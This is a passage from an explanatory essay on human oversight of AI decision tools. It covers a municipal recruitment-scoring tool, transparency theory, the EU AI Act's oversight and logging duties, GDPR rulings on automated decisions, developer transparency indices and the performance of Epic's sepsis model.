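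The tool would replace some of these steps. It first removes candidates who fail a mandatory requirement. The rest answer questions in a chat, following a template that the developer and the municipality write together. The tool scores each answer separately, combines the scores and gives the recruiter a ranked list with a score for every question. Brännström and colleagues compared three ways of fitting it into the municipality's process:

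- *Intake only.* The tool collects applications and checks the mandatory requirements. People then assess everyone who passes, as before.
- *Replacing the first scores.* The shortlist meeting still takes place, but the participants receive the tool's ranking instead of scoring candidates themselves.
- *Setting the shortlist.* The meeting disappears. Candidates above a cut-off in the ranking go on to the interview, and the others are out.

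Brännström and colleagues listed 24 questions for five roles: the candidate, the recruiter, the hiring manager, the HR manager and the appeals assessor, who examines contested decisions. The recruiter has to know whether a candidate meets the criteria and what supports her assessment. The hiring manager has to justify his choice and take responsibility for how the municipality reached it. The assessor has to reconstruct the basis of a decision and find out whether people followed the procedure. For each question, they judged whether the role could answer it under each design. The table shows four of their ratings.

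| Role and question | Before the tool, or intake only | Tool replaces the first scores | Tool sets the shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiter: does this candidate meet the criteria? | Yes | Partly | Partly above the cut-off, no below it |
| Hiring manager: can I justify this candidate over the others? | Yes | Partly | Partly above the cut-off, does not arise below it |
| Appeals assessor: what was the decision based on? | Yes, through another role | Partly | Partly |
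| Appeals assessor: was the designed procedure actually followed? | No | Partly | Partly |

Using the tool only for intake changes none of the 24 ratings. Before the tool, 15 questions were fully answerable, some of them only with help from another role. If the tool replaces the first scores, 11 of those 15 are no longer fully answerable. The software is the same in both designs, so no one could have found this difference by evaluating the tool alone.

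The loss comes partly from recruiters no longer scoring the CVs themselves. A recruiter who has scored them brings her own opinion of each candidate to the meeting, and the four-grade score is only a rough summary of that opinion. If the tool ranked the candidates, she would arrive without an opinion of her own. Accepting the ranking would take no effort, but to challenge it she would have to read the detailed scores of many candidates. Brännström and colleagues expect this to encourage automation bias, though they infer it from the map, since nobody had yet held such a meeting.

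If the tool sets the shortlist, nobody at the municipality assesses the candidates below the cut-off. The hiring manager can still judge the people he interviews, but he cannot reinstate candidates he has never heard of, and the question "Which candidate should I select?" does not arise for them. He is still accountable for the whole decision, and Brännström and colleagues rate his question about taking responsibility as blocked for this excluded group.

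The last row of the table, by contrast, shows an improvement. Before the tool, the assessor could not check whether people had followed the procedure, because the meetings left only personal notes and rough scores. The tool would at least leave a score for each question. Adding AI to a poorly documented human process can therefore make some questions easier to answer while making others harder.

These ratings are analysts' judgments, and Brännström and colleagues call the questions illustrative. In place of a full legal analysis, they used the professional responsibilities that interviewees described. Nobody asked recruiters to answer the questions while using the tool, so the table shows what the information would allow people to answer, which may differ from what they could answer in practice.

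### A score with two possible origins

The tool scores most candidates automatically and sends the rest to outsourced human evaluators. Candidates scored by a person receive no automated scores. The documentation describes the criterion for choosing between the two methods, but the recruiter cannot tell from the output which one was used for a particular candidate, because the total and the score for each question look the same either way.

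The automated scoring treats each answer independently, whereas a human evaluator's view of later answers depends on the earlier ones. Identical totals may therefore not measure quite the same thing. A recruiter who assumes that the tool produced every score will be right about most candidates, but her screen doesn't show which ones a human scored.

One of her questions is "Can I verify that candidates were treated consistently and without discrimination?" To answer it for two candidates, she needs to know whether they went through the same procedure. She may know from the documentation that some candidates go to human evaluators, but she can't see whether either of these two did. Without that information, she also can't choose a sensible intervention. If she doubts an automated score, she might look for a misread answer or ask the developer to examine the model. If she doubts a human evaluator's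 score, she might ask for a second evaluator.

Brännström and colleagues illustrate the problem with an imagined appeal. A rejected candidate gave hostile replies to questions 3 and 4 and scored zero on both. The answers to questions 5 to 20 show high competence but have uniformly low scores. The assessor can explain the zeros, and she knows that the tool scores answers independently, so the hostile replies should not have affected the rest. A human evaluator may have taken offence, or the scoring model may have a fault, but she cannot tell which because she can see neither the route the answers took nor the model's internal logic.

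The candidate cannot help her much. The chat only collected his answers, and the scoring took place separately, but he probably imagines a single AI that formed an impression of him as they talked. He might complain that the AI turned against him after question 4, a complaint that would rest on a false assumption if the automated route scored him. He knows what happened during the chat and the assessor knows how the scoring is supposed to work, but even together they could not determine which route his answers took.

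The same gap affected people in other roles. The HR manager, for instance, could not trace where candidates' personal data went, because some of it passed to outside evaluators. After the assessment, the municipality introduced logging for informal decisions and required the developer to disclose which candidates human evaluators had scored. This disclosure helps people with different duties, but it does not give the recruiter tools for searching answers, changing assessments and re-running scores with altered answers. Brännström and colleagues rank the lack of these tools almost as high among the problems as the missing information. They studied the tool before the municipality used it, so they have no evidence on whether recruiters who see the disclosure will catch more mistakes.

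### The algorithm, the code and the run

Even if the developer published the scoring algorithm, the assessor would not learn from it what happened to her candidate. Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, distinguishes three things a person can know about a computation.

Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules a system uses to turn inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm. In one of Creel's examples, scientists on the Dark Energy Survey computed the same model with two standard cosmology software packages and, by comparing the results, found coding errors that other users had not noticed. Run transparency is knowledge of the program as it ran on a particular occasion, including the hardware and the input data. When cosmic rays flip bits in the electronics of a balloon-borne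 telescope, inspecting the algorithm or the code would not reveal the fault, because both are correct.

Creel argues that one kind of transparency does not guarantee another. Intervening in a single case requires run transparency. The recruiter needs to know which answers the tool received from this candidate and who or what scored them. The radiologist needs to know whether this patient moved during the scan.

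But knowledge of the run is rarely enough. The assessor noticed the odd scores only because she knew that the algorithm treats answers independently. Similarly, a radiologist who sees calcium under a heatmap learns more from it if she knows that the tool tends to mistake calcium for blood. An overseer therefore needs the record of the case and enough functional knowledge to interpret it. She can usually leave the code to the developer, who needs it to repair a fault.

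A record is still needed even when explanation software is available. Creel discusses LIME, a method that fits a simple model to a complex model's behavior around a single decision and lists the factors that mattered most. It might show a doctor that a diagnosis of flu rested on sneezing, headache and the absence of fatigue. Creel counts this as a partial form of functional transparency that adds no information about the run. If the municipality applied LIME to the scoring model to explain the result of a candidate whom a human evaluator had scored, LIME would produce plausible reasons for a calculation that played no part in that result.

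Creel sets aside cases in which a company withholds information and focuses on systems that remain opaque even to skilled users. The recruitment tool has both problems. Perhaps nobody can explain in detail how its language models score a free-text answer, but the developer could disclose which route a candidate took without any advance in explaining AI.

### Questions whose answers change nothing today

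The previous section's test and this one can give different results for the same fact. Amin and colleagues define a signal's value in terms of the losses at stake and how the signal relates to the outcome. Their definition accounts for who is asking and what that person owes to others only if the analyst has included these in the losses.

Suppose that human and automated scores predict job performance equally well. Knowing which kind of score a candidate received would then not change the recruiter's shortlist. She would still have a legitimate reason to ask, because she needs this information to verify that the municipality treated candidates consistently.

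A decision theorist could reply that the analyst has drawn the decision too narrowly and should include later appeals. Suppose one in 1,000 candidates appeals, and a record of the route saves 200 in staff time per appeal. The municipality should then keep the record if it costs less than 0.2 per candidate. The two accounts often agree, because storing one more field is cheap. But if the record cost 0.5 per candidate, the calculation would favour dropping it, and the rare candidate who did appeal would have no way to find out what had happened, even though a right to contest a decision does not lapse because few people use it. Brännström and colleagues cite the legal scholar Margot Kaminski, who argues that other legal rights often determine what transparency has to provide. For example, someone with a right to have errors corrected must be able to see them.

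Keeping records to fulfil duties also gives some protection against failures nobody has imagined, which the value calculation does not include. If the municipality learns next year that one group of outside evaluators marked too harshly, it can find the affected candidates only if it recorded each candidate's route.

Answerability also has a large gap, because none of the 24 questions is about how often the tool's scores are wrong. A recruiter could know who scored a candidate, on which answers and against which criteria, and still not know whether such scores predict anything. The error rate was the starting point of the value calculation and the first item on the radiologist's list. Brännström and colleagues could add a question about it, since their model allows for statistics over many runs, but they couldn't tell from the model that the question was missing. The ratings also don't show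 which unanswerable question a hospital or a municipality should deal with first, whereas the value calculation can at least rank the questions by what answering each would save.

A deployer can therefore use the duties of each role to decide what the system must record and who may look it up, and the value of information to decide what to show a busy overseer. The route that a candidate's answers took might belong in a record that the recruiter can open when she has a reason to, while a warning that should change her decision belongs on the screen. Neither test helps an overseer who has no authority to act on what she learns. Brännström and colleagues note that AI systems often give information to one person while someone at another level of the organisation is accountable for the decision.

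The model also takes the list of questions as given, so somebody has to write it. Brännström and colleagues report that many deployers struggle to say what their staff must be able to explain once an AI system is involved. If a deployer leaves a question off the list, its system may count as transparent to every role only because of that omission. For high-risk systems, the deployer can't decide the whole list alone, because the AI Act gives developers and deployers separate duties to inform and oversee.

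## What the law requires overseers to understand

The European Union's AI Act lists what a human overseer must be able to understand, notice and do, but leaves developers, deployers, regulators and eventually courts to decide how much information that takes. Such open standards are common in law. Drivers, for example, must take reasonable care, and judges have worked out what that means over a century of accident cases.

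No court has yet interpreted the Act's standard for overseers, because the duties it belongs to do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as recruitment tools, and to 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in regulated products. The later date would normally apply to a bleeding detector sold as a medical device.

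### What Article 14 requires

The European Commission's online edition of the Act gives the text as amended in July 2026. Its central rule on overseers, Article 14, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. "As appropriate and proportionate", the developer must supply the system in a way that enables the overseer:

- to properly understand its relevant capacities and limitations, and to monitor it so that she can detect and deal with anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance;
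- to remain aware of automation bias;
- to interpret its output correctly, taking into account the interpretation tools available;
- to decide in any particular situation not to use it, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- to intervene in its operation or bring it to a halt in a safe state, for instance with a stop button.

How much an overseer must understand depends mostly on the words "properly" and "correctly". A radiologist who knows that the tool confuses calcium with blood understands one of its limitations, but the article does not settle whether she must also know how often this happens. It requires oversight measures to match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use, so the developer of a bleeding detector presumably must do more to inform her than the developer of a low-stakes tool.

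The article is more exact about remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for example from camera footage. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for police, migration, border and asylum work. The article still does not specify how much each of them must know about the system.

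### Instructions, training and logs

The developer passes on most of this knowledge through the instructions for use, and Article 13 lists the minimum they must contain. The table compares those required contents with what the radiologist needed to know about her flagged scan.

| What the radiologist needs to know | Closest item in the instructions | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| How often a flag is right on patients like hers | Expected accuracy and its metrics; performance for particular groups "when appropriate" | Which metrics; results at her own hospital |
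| What the tool mistakes for blood or overlooks | Known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect accuracy | How detailed the account must be |
| Whether it handles this scan badly | Specifications for input data, "when appropriate" | Whether she gets a warning on the scan itself |
| What follows from either mistake | Known or foreseeable circumstances that may create risks to health, safety or rights | How to weigh one mistake against the other |
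| How her own eye compares | None | The whole question |

The share of flags that are correct depends on how common bleeds are, as well as on the tool's detection and false-alarm rates. The Geneva figures imply that about 15% of the scans there showed a bleed and that the tool wrongly flagged about 5.5% of the others. At a hospital where only 5% of scans show a bleed, about 44% of flags would be correct at the same detection and false-alarm rates, compared with 73% in Geneva. A developer could report both rates accurately, and a radiologist would still misjudge how often a flag is correct unless somebody did this calculation for her hospital.

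The instructions must be "concise, complete, correct and clear", and it will often be hard to make them both concise and complete. They are written for the deployer, so the radiologist depends on the hospital to pass on their contents. Article 26 requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. The article does not define "necessary", and it leaves deployers free to organise their own resources.

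Article 26 also requires the hospital, as deployer, to suspend use of the tool if it has reason to think the tool may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions. The hospital must then promptly tell the developer or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the public body that enforces the Act. The safety officer is the person most likely to notice such a risk.

An overseer needs records of what the system did. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be capable of logging events automatically, including events that help identify risks and monitor the system in use. Deployers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. If a municipality uses such a system to score job applicants, a rejected candidate who appeals after eight months might find that it has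 deleted the record of how he was scored.

It is also unclear whether the log would have helped him. The Act sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, where the log must identify the people who verified each result. Article 12 does not expressly require a recruitment tool's log to record whether software or a human evaluator scored the answers. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs, timestamps, model versions and errors are insufficient for high-risk work that people and AI do together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation and oversight that nobody exercised. For example, a municipality could log every score without recording whether a recruiter looked at the answers.

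### When another company built the model

A company may build a recruitment tool on another company's general-purpose model, which can perform many different tasks. Article 53 of the Act requires the model's developer to give companies that build on it documentation that provides a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations, subject to protection for trade secrets. This duty has applied since August 2025. Models released under a free and open-source licence are exempt unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

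Annex XII lists the documentation's minimum contents, which include the model's intended tasks, its acceptable use policy, its architecture and number of parameters, the formats of its inputs and outputs, the technical means of integrating it, and information about its training data. It does not list test results or error rates. A developer could argue that the general duty to explain limitations covers these, but it could also complete the whole list without giving any. The documentation goes to the company that builds the tool, and this article gives the municipality and its recruiters no right to it.

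The Digital Omnibus is more specific about deployers that change a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. Such a deployer takes on the developer's duties, and the original developer must tell it about "known limitations and failure modes" and provide documentation and technical access. But the original developer owes none of this if it has clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. A municipality that used an ordinary chatbot to rank job applicants could therefore become the legal developer of a high-risk system without any right to learn how the chatbot fails.

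### Missing standards and a weaker literacy duty

Harmonised standards are supposed to turn the Act's general wording into technical specifications, and a developer that follows them is presumed to comply with the law. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the Commission requested the standards for high-risk systems in May 2023, and the two European standards bodies responsible missed deadlines in April and August 2025. One standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026. The rest are still in development, so no harmonised standard yet specifies what "properly understand" involves. In November the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, addressed how these bodies work, and the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that she wants the process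 to be more open.

Official guidance has the same gap. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which are not binding, help companies work out whether a system is high-risk. The Commission plans separate guidelines on the requirements for such systems and the duties of developers and deployers. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reported that the Commission aimed to adopt the final classification guidelines by the end of 2026.

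The Omnibus has also weakened a duty that already applies. Since February 2025, Article 4 had required developers and deployers of all AI systems to do their best to ensure a "sufficient" level of AI literacy among their staff. They now have to take measures to "support the development" of AI literacy, but need not guarantee any specific level for any individual. One stated reason is the burden on smaller companies. Article 26 will still require overseers of high-risk systems to have the necessary competence, but not until December 2027 at the earliest. Until then, the Act has no firmer rule than Article 4 about overseers' knowledge.

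Some overseers may wait much longer. A developer that lawfully put one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays unchanged. Systems for public authorities have a separate final deadline. The Commission must also specify by August 2027 where product law already gives equivalent protection, and it can then limit the Act's requirements for those products, including Articles 13 and 14. A radiologist whose hospital bought its bleeding detector in 2026 may never benefit from these two articles unless the developer significantly changes the product.

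### Who can prevent automation bias

Article 14 requires the developer to make overseers aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that this duty does not match the causes of the bias. Psychologists trace it to the interface and how it presents information, which the developer controls, but also to workload, training, accountability, tiredness and the social environment. Most of these other causes depend on the deployer, such as the hospital that decides how many scans a radiologist has to read.

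Article 26 does not mention automation bias, but Laux and Ruschemeier read the two articles together and conclude that "necessary" training and support should include making overseers aware of it, to the extent that the deployer controls its causes. They call this reading plausible, and no court has confirmed it.

Laux and Ruschemeier also expect developers to treat the duty as a matter of notification, met by a sentence in the manual telling the overseer that people tend to rely too much on AI. They reject this reading because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, so in their view a developer has to find out whether its measures work. The opposing reading has some support in the text, which only requires that overseers be "enabled" to remain aware of this tendency. If Laux and Ruschemeier are right, a developer would have to test its warnings on people before it could claim to comply.

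A breach could lead to a substantial fine, but it would be hard to prove. One wrong decision rarely shows that the overseer was biased by the AI, since she might have misread a scan without it too. Laux and Ruschemeier think courts will have to rely on experts to review the working conditions and the records, including timestamps that show how long each decision took. What the logs contain would therefore matter for enforcement too.

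Sometimes there is no agreed right answer to measure bias against. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example in which the developer of a recruitment tool treats a result as fair if a minority group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The tool invites three of ten women and four of ten men, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's. This is below the developer's threshold, but with groups this small, one more invitation to a woman would have made the rates equal. The overseer may reasonably decide that the process was fair. She is also not bound by the 80% threshold, because EU discrimination law relies more on context than on a fixed ratio. She would therefore need to know some law as well as the tool to "correctly interpret" the output.

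Under this rule, developers worried about fines might design systems that encourage overseers to reject too many outputs. Overseers would then reject outputs more readily without getting better at telling correct ones from incorrect ones, and the extra mistakes would harm deployers and the people affected. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the harmonised standards should refer to the current state of research on automation bias, perhaps with a checklist of causes and remedies that psychologists have verified.

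### When a human decision counts as automated

Data protection law already applies to many of these decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions for contracts, authorisation by law and explicit consent. An organisation might try to avoid the rule by having an employee approve every output, so European data protection authorities stated in 2018 guidelines that human involvement must be meaningful. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

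This test mostly concerns knowledge of the case. "Competence" might also include knowing how often the tool's scores are wrong, but the guidelines do not specify this.

In its 2023 *SCHUFA* ruling, the EU Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated the probability that people would repay, and lenders used these scores. Laux and Ruschemeier infer that a deployer could satisfy the AI Act's oversight rules and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR. For example, a well-informed loan officer who follows nearly every score because the scores are nearly always right might satisfy Article 14 of the AI Act, but the scores might still count as automated decisions.

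Under the UK GDPR, as amended by the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it. Anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was based on profiling. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful, but the Act itself doesn't list what the person involved has to know.

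Failing the test has milder consequences in the UK. EU law generally prohibits solely automated significant decisions unless an exception applies. UK law now generally permits such decisions if the organisation informs the person affected and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. A British company therefore has less reason either to add a token human reviewer or to pay for a well-informed one.

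A more recent EU ruling, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), concerns what a person affected by an automated decision has a right to learn. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. Where the company claims trade secrets, a court or authority must weigh the competing interests. An employee who has to explain such a refusal would need much the same information, but the ruling does not give the employee a right to it.

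### Assumptions about people

In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, examines twelve common assumptions about oversight that it considers mistaken or too optimistic. It illustrates each with a case. The table lists five of the assumptions.

| Assumption | Case | What went wrong |
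|---|---|---|
| Systems hand over to a person in unusual situations | Babylon's symptom checker, used in a British health service | It failed to detect serious conditions such as heart attacks |
| Overseers know what to do | A tool for assessing the risk of partner violence, Basque Country | Judges and police officers often lacked the training to interpret its scores |
| Overseers have adequate means to override | Profiling of job seekers, Poland, 2014–2019 | Advisers had heavy workloads and no clear guidelines, and some managers discouraged or prohibited overrides |
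| Oversight can make up for a weak system | IBM's Watson for Oncology | Many doctors lacked the time, tools or understanding to challenge its advice |
| Overseers intend to reduce the risk | Australia's Robodebt scheme, 2016–2019 | Targets rewarded staff for the number of debt notices rather than their accuracy |

The EDPS also doubts that explanations of a system's workings reliably improve oversight, because they tend to describe routine cases and may not reveal when the system is handling a case it isn't suited to. Experiments testing whether explanations help have had mixed results. Where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS advises deployers to presume that the decision is automated and to arrange oversight accordingly.

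The paper disclaims any legal interpretation, but several of these assumptions are close to what the AI Act requires. Article 14 presupposes that a developer can enable an overseer to detect anomalies, and Article 26 that a deployer can find people with the necessary competence. The EDPS chose its cases to illustrate failures, so they don't show how often oversight works. Most of the systems are also old. Current AI would probably miss fewer heart attacks, but better models would not have helped the Polish advisers whose managers forbade overrides.

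### The objection that the law demands the impossible

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies and argued that people cannot do what the policies require. The research he reviewed suggested that people are bad at judging the quality of algorithmic advice and at deciding when to override it, and that neither explanations nor training had reliably solved this. He also argued that the policies do harm by making flawed systems look acceptable. An agency can adopt a controversial algorithm because a human will check it, and can blame that human when the algorithm fails.

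Green would move the burden of proof to the agency that wants to use the algorithm. Before adopting it, the agency would have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review and approve the case. The agency could not cite its overseers as a safeguard without showing that they catch errors.

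A recent experiment that the EDPS describes gives some support to his first objection. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested 1,400 professionals in human resources and lending. Some saw recommendations from an AI designed to reduce bias, and others saw recommendations from one that was not. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their employer's interests ahead of fairness. But their intentions seem to have been at least as much of a problem as their knowledge, so a better manual might not have changed the result.

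One reply is that oversight can work under the right conditions, such as the four that Sterz and colleagues identify and the EDPS adopts. This answers the claim that oversight is impossible in general, but it doesn't help an agency that has no evidence its own overseers meet those conditions, which is Green's main concern.

Developers of high-risk systems must also meet the AI Act's separate requirements for risk management, data quality and accuracy. Article 14 presents human oversight as a protection against risks that persist despite these requirements. The EDPS agrees that oversight should complement a sound system and never be used to excuse a poor one. Whether the other requirements prevent the false reassurance that worries Green depends on how strictly authorities enforce them.

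Institutional review also seems unable to replace the person on shift. A review before adoption cannot determine what a radiologist should do about tonight's scan, and it may be out of date after the next software update. Green's proposal would still leave her the override, but the hospital would need evidence that she can use it well before relying on it as a safeguard.

The AI Act requires a small part of what he proposes. Under Article 27, public bodies and some private deployers must assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use certain high-risk systems, and describe how they will carry out human oversight. They send the results to the market surveillance authority, but they don't need its approval or evidence that the oversight works. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that testing each oversight arrangement for automation bias could be the "gold standard", though they doubt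 that lawmakers would impose the cost on every high-risk system. A municipality could run a modest version by planting known errors among real scores and counting how many its recruiters catch. To choose realistic errors, it would need to know how the tool tends to fail, and it depends largely on the developer for that information.

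## What is lost between the developer and the deployer

A recruiter can learn how her tool tends to fail only if the developer knows, is willing to say, and tells someone who passes it on. The AI Act will eventually require developers to supply some of this knowledge. But this requirement doesn't help if nobody has measured a weakness, or if the purchasing department receives a warning and doesn't pass it on to the recruiter.

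### One fact on its way to the screen

The bleeding detector in Geneva found only two of eight chronic subdural haematomas. A radiologist who knew this would look harder at the scan of an elderly patient who fell three weeks ago, even if the tool had found nothing. If the product has the same weakness everywhere, that fact has to pass through several organisations before it reaches her, and any of them can fail to pass it on.

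The developer may never have measured the detection rate for such cases. Geneva had eight of them in 2,153 scans, so a test set of 500 consecutive scans from a similar hospital would contain about two. Even eight are too few to estimate the rate precisely, because finding two of eight is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 65%.

Even if the developer collected enough cases, an average can hide the result. Leaving all eight haematomas out of the Geneva figures would raise the overall detection rate only from 84% to about 85.5%. A developer that publishes one rate for all bleeds therefore does not reveal the problem.

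A developer that has broken the results down by type of bleed may treat the breakdown as confidential. An integrator (a company that combines several suppliers' tools or builds on another company's model) may offer a viewer that has a field for the flag but not for a caveat. If the caveat reaches the hospital, it may be one sentence in a long manual that no radiologist opens. If the developer later updates the model, the update may fix the weakness or create a new one among fresh bleeds, and in either case the sentence in the manual will be out of date.

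These failures need different remedies. For example, a contract can require a developer to share a figure, but only if the developer has calculated it.

### What the developer has and the deployer lacks

*Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) identifies seven things that AI companies hold and their opponents in court usually lack. The paper is about legal disputes, in which somebody has to prove what a system did. Oversight needs less than that, and the table gives a rough idea of how much.

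| What the developer has | What oversight needs from it |
|---|---|
| The model | The deployer needs to run its own test cases. The overseer seldom needs to see inside. |
| Data | Both need to know which groups the training and test data covered, but seldom the records themselves. |
| Documentation | The overseer needs the known failures and the reasons for settings such as alert thresholds. |
| Logs from actual use | The overseer needs the record of her own cases, and the deployer needs enough records to calculate error rates. |
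| Expertise | The deployer needs somebody who knows what to ask for and can interpret the answer. |
| Computing power | The deployer's analysts may need it for large tests. The overseer does not. |
| Infrastructure, such as testing software | The same analysts need it. |

Documentation and logs matter most during a shift, but documentation can be accurate and still leave out the cause of an error, as disputes over DNA software have shown. In a 2015 case, a California appeals court refused a defendant the source code of TrueAllele, a program that estimates how strongly a DNA sample points to a suspect. The court thought the published descriptions of its method were enough. In 2021 a New Jersey court ordered access to the same program's code. The defence there had pointed to FST, a program based on the same method, whose code an earlier court had ordered released. An audit of that code had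 revealed an undocumented step in which FST left out weakly informative parts of the DNA, which could overstate the likelihood of guilt.

New Jersey was the exception. Cen and colleagues counted 24 proceedings over TrueAllele's code, and courts refused access in 21 of them. They describe a Catch-22 in which a party has to show why it needs the evidence before seeing it, but has to see it to show why. A hospital has a milder version of this problem, because it is unlikely to ask for the detection rate on chronic subdural haematomas unless it already suspects a weakness there.

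Documentation can also note that information is missing without supplying it. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a tool that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending, at sentencing. It required every report containing a score to warn the judge that the method was proprietary, that the scores came from group data, and that nobody had validated the tool on Wisconsin's population. A judge who reads the warning knows to be careful, but not whether the defendant's score is likely to be too high or too low.

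### What developers publish

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of foundation models (also called general-purpose models) on 100 yes-or-no transparency indicators. Seven companies reported on themselves, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six from public sources. Two people scored each indicator independently, agreeing 89.4% of the time, and the companies could then contest the results. The average score was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

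Some indicators, such as water use and organisation charts, are of no use to an overseer. The results on more relevant ones were mixed:

- Twelve of the 13 companies published evaluations of what their models can do, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results with the model.
- Three published evidence of how well their safeguards work.
- None disclosed how much the test questions overlapped with the training data. Without this, nobody outside can tell how far a high score reflects memorised answers.
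- All 13 published a change log, but six disclosed no protocol for numbering and retiring versions, so a company that builds on their models may struggle to tell which version it is using.

The average was 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024, and Wan and colleagues conclude that progress has reversed. The comparison is shaky because they introduced 55 new indicators, kept only nine unchanged, made several stricter and scored a different set of companies. Fewer companies also wrote their own reports than in 2024, and those reports tend to score about twice as high as the ones the researchers compile. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also reports a decline, though probably based on the same scores.

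Individual changes are firmer evidence. In 2024 Amazon said it would notify customers of new versions of its Titan models and give them time to migrate. In 2025 it said it does not publicly disclose versioning protocols for its newer Nova models, although its cloud platform labels each model with its life cycle stage. This loss is more serious for a deployer than most of the points that other companies dropped.

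Many deployers now buy an agent, an AI system that plans and takes many steps with tools, and so depend on at least one more company. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) records 45 facts about each of 30 widely used agents, as of 31 December 2025. The researchers relied on public information and gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 drew substantive comments. Eight of the 45 facts concern safety, and the researchers found no public information for 135 of the resulting 240 safety items. For 25 agents they found no results of internal safety tests. Only four agents, ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, had their own system card, a document that describes how the developer tested the agent.

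Nearly all the agents run on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so a buyer can usually read about the underlying model. But Staufer and colleagues point out that an agent's safety also depends on its tools, memory and permissions, which the model's documentation doesn't cover. The platforms that businesses use to build their own agents had the most missing safety information, with 66% of the safety entries empty, compared with 44% for chat products. The three highest scorers on the transparency index all sell mainly to businesses, so business customers may be able to learn a good deal about a model but very little about the agent they use.

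A year earlier, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) also found plenty of information on what agents can do and little on safety. The second index used different criteria for choosing agents, so comparing the two does not give a reliable trend. Neither the agent index nor the transparency index covers what developers tell their customers privately. Epic Systems, for example, gives its customers unpublished details of how it developed its sepsis model.

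### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment improves a patient's chances. Epic, which supplies electronic health records to many US hospitals, released a model in 2018 that regularly scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. If the score passes a threshold, a nurse or doctor gets an alert and has to decide what to do. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

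Researchers usually grade such models by the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Epic's documentation reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan then tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays and reported an AUROC of 0.63 in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021). At a threshold within the range Epic recommended, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. It raised an alert in 18% of stays, and the patient had sepsis in only 12% of those stays.

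Other hospitals got very different results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside validations ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. In 2022 Epic released a second version, which each hospital can tune on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tracked both versions across 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version on 198,494 visits at Mass General Brigham, a Boston-area hospital group.

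| Version and evaluation | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Version 1, Epic's figures | 0.76–0.83 |
| Version 1, Michigan, published 2021 | 0.63 |
| Version 1, four health systems | 0.65–0.84 |
| Version 2, Epic's figures | 0.83–0.86 |
| Version 2, four health systems | 0.82–0.92 |
| Version 2, Mass General Brigham | 0.85–0.94, depending on the definition of sepsis |

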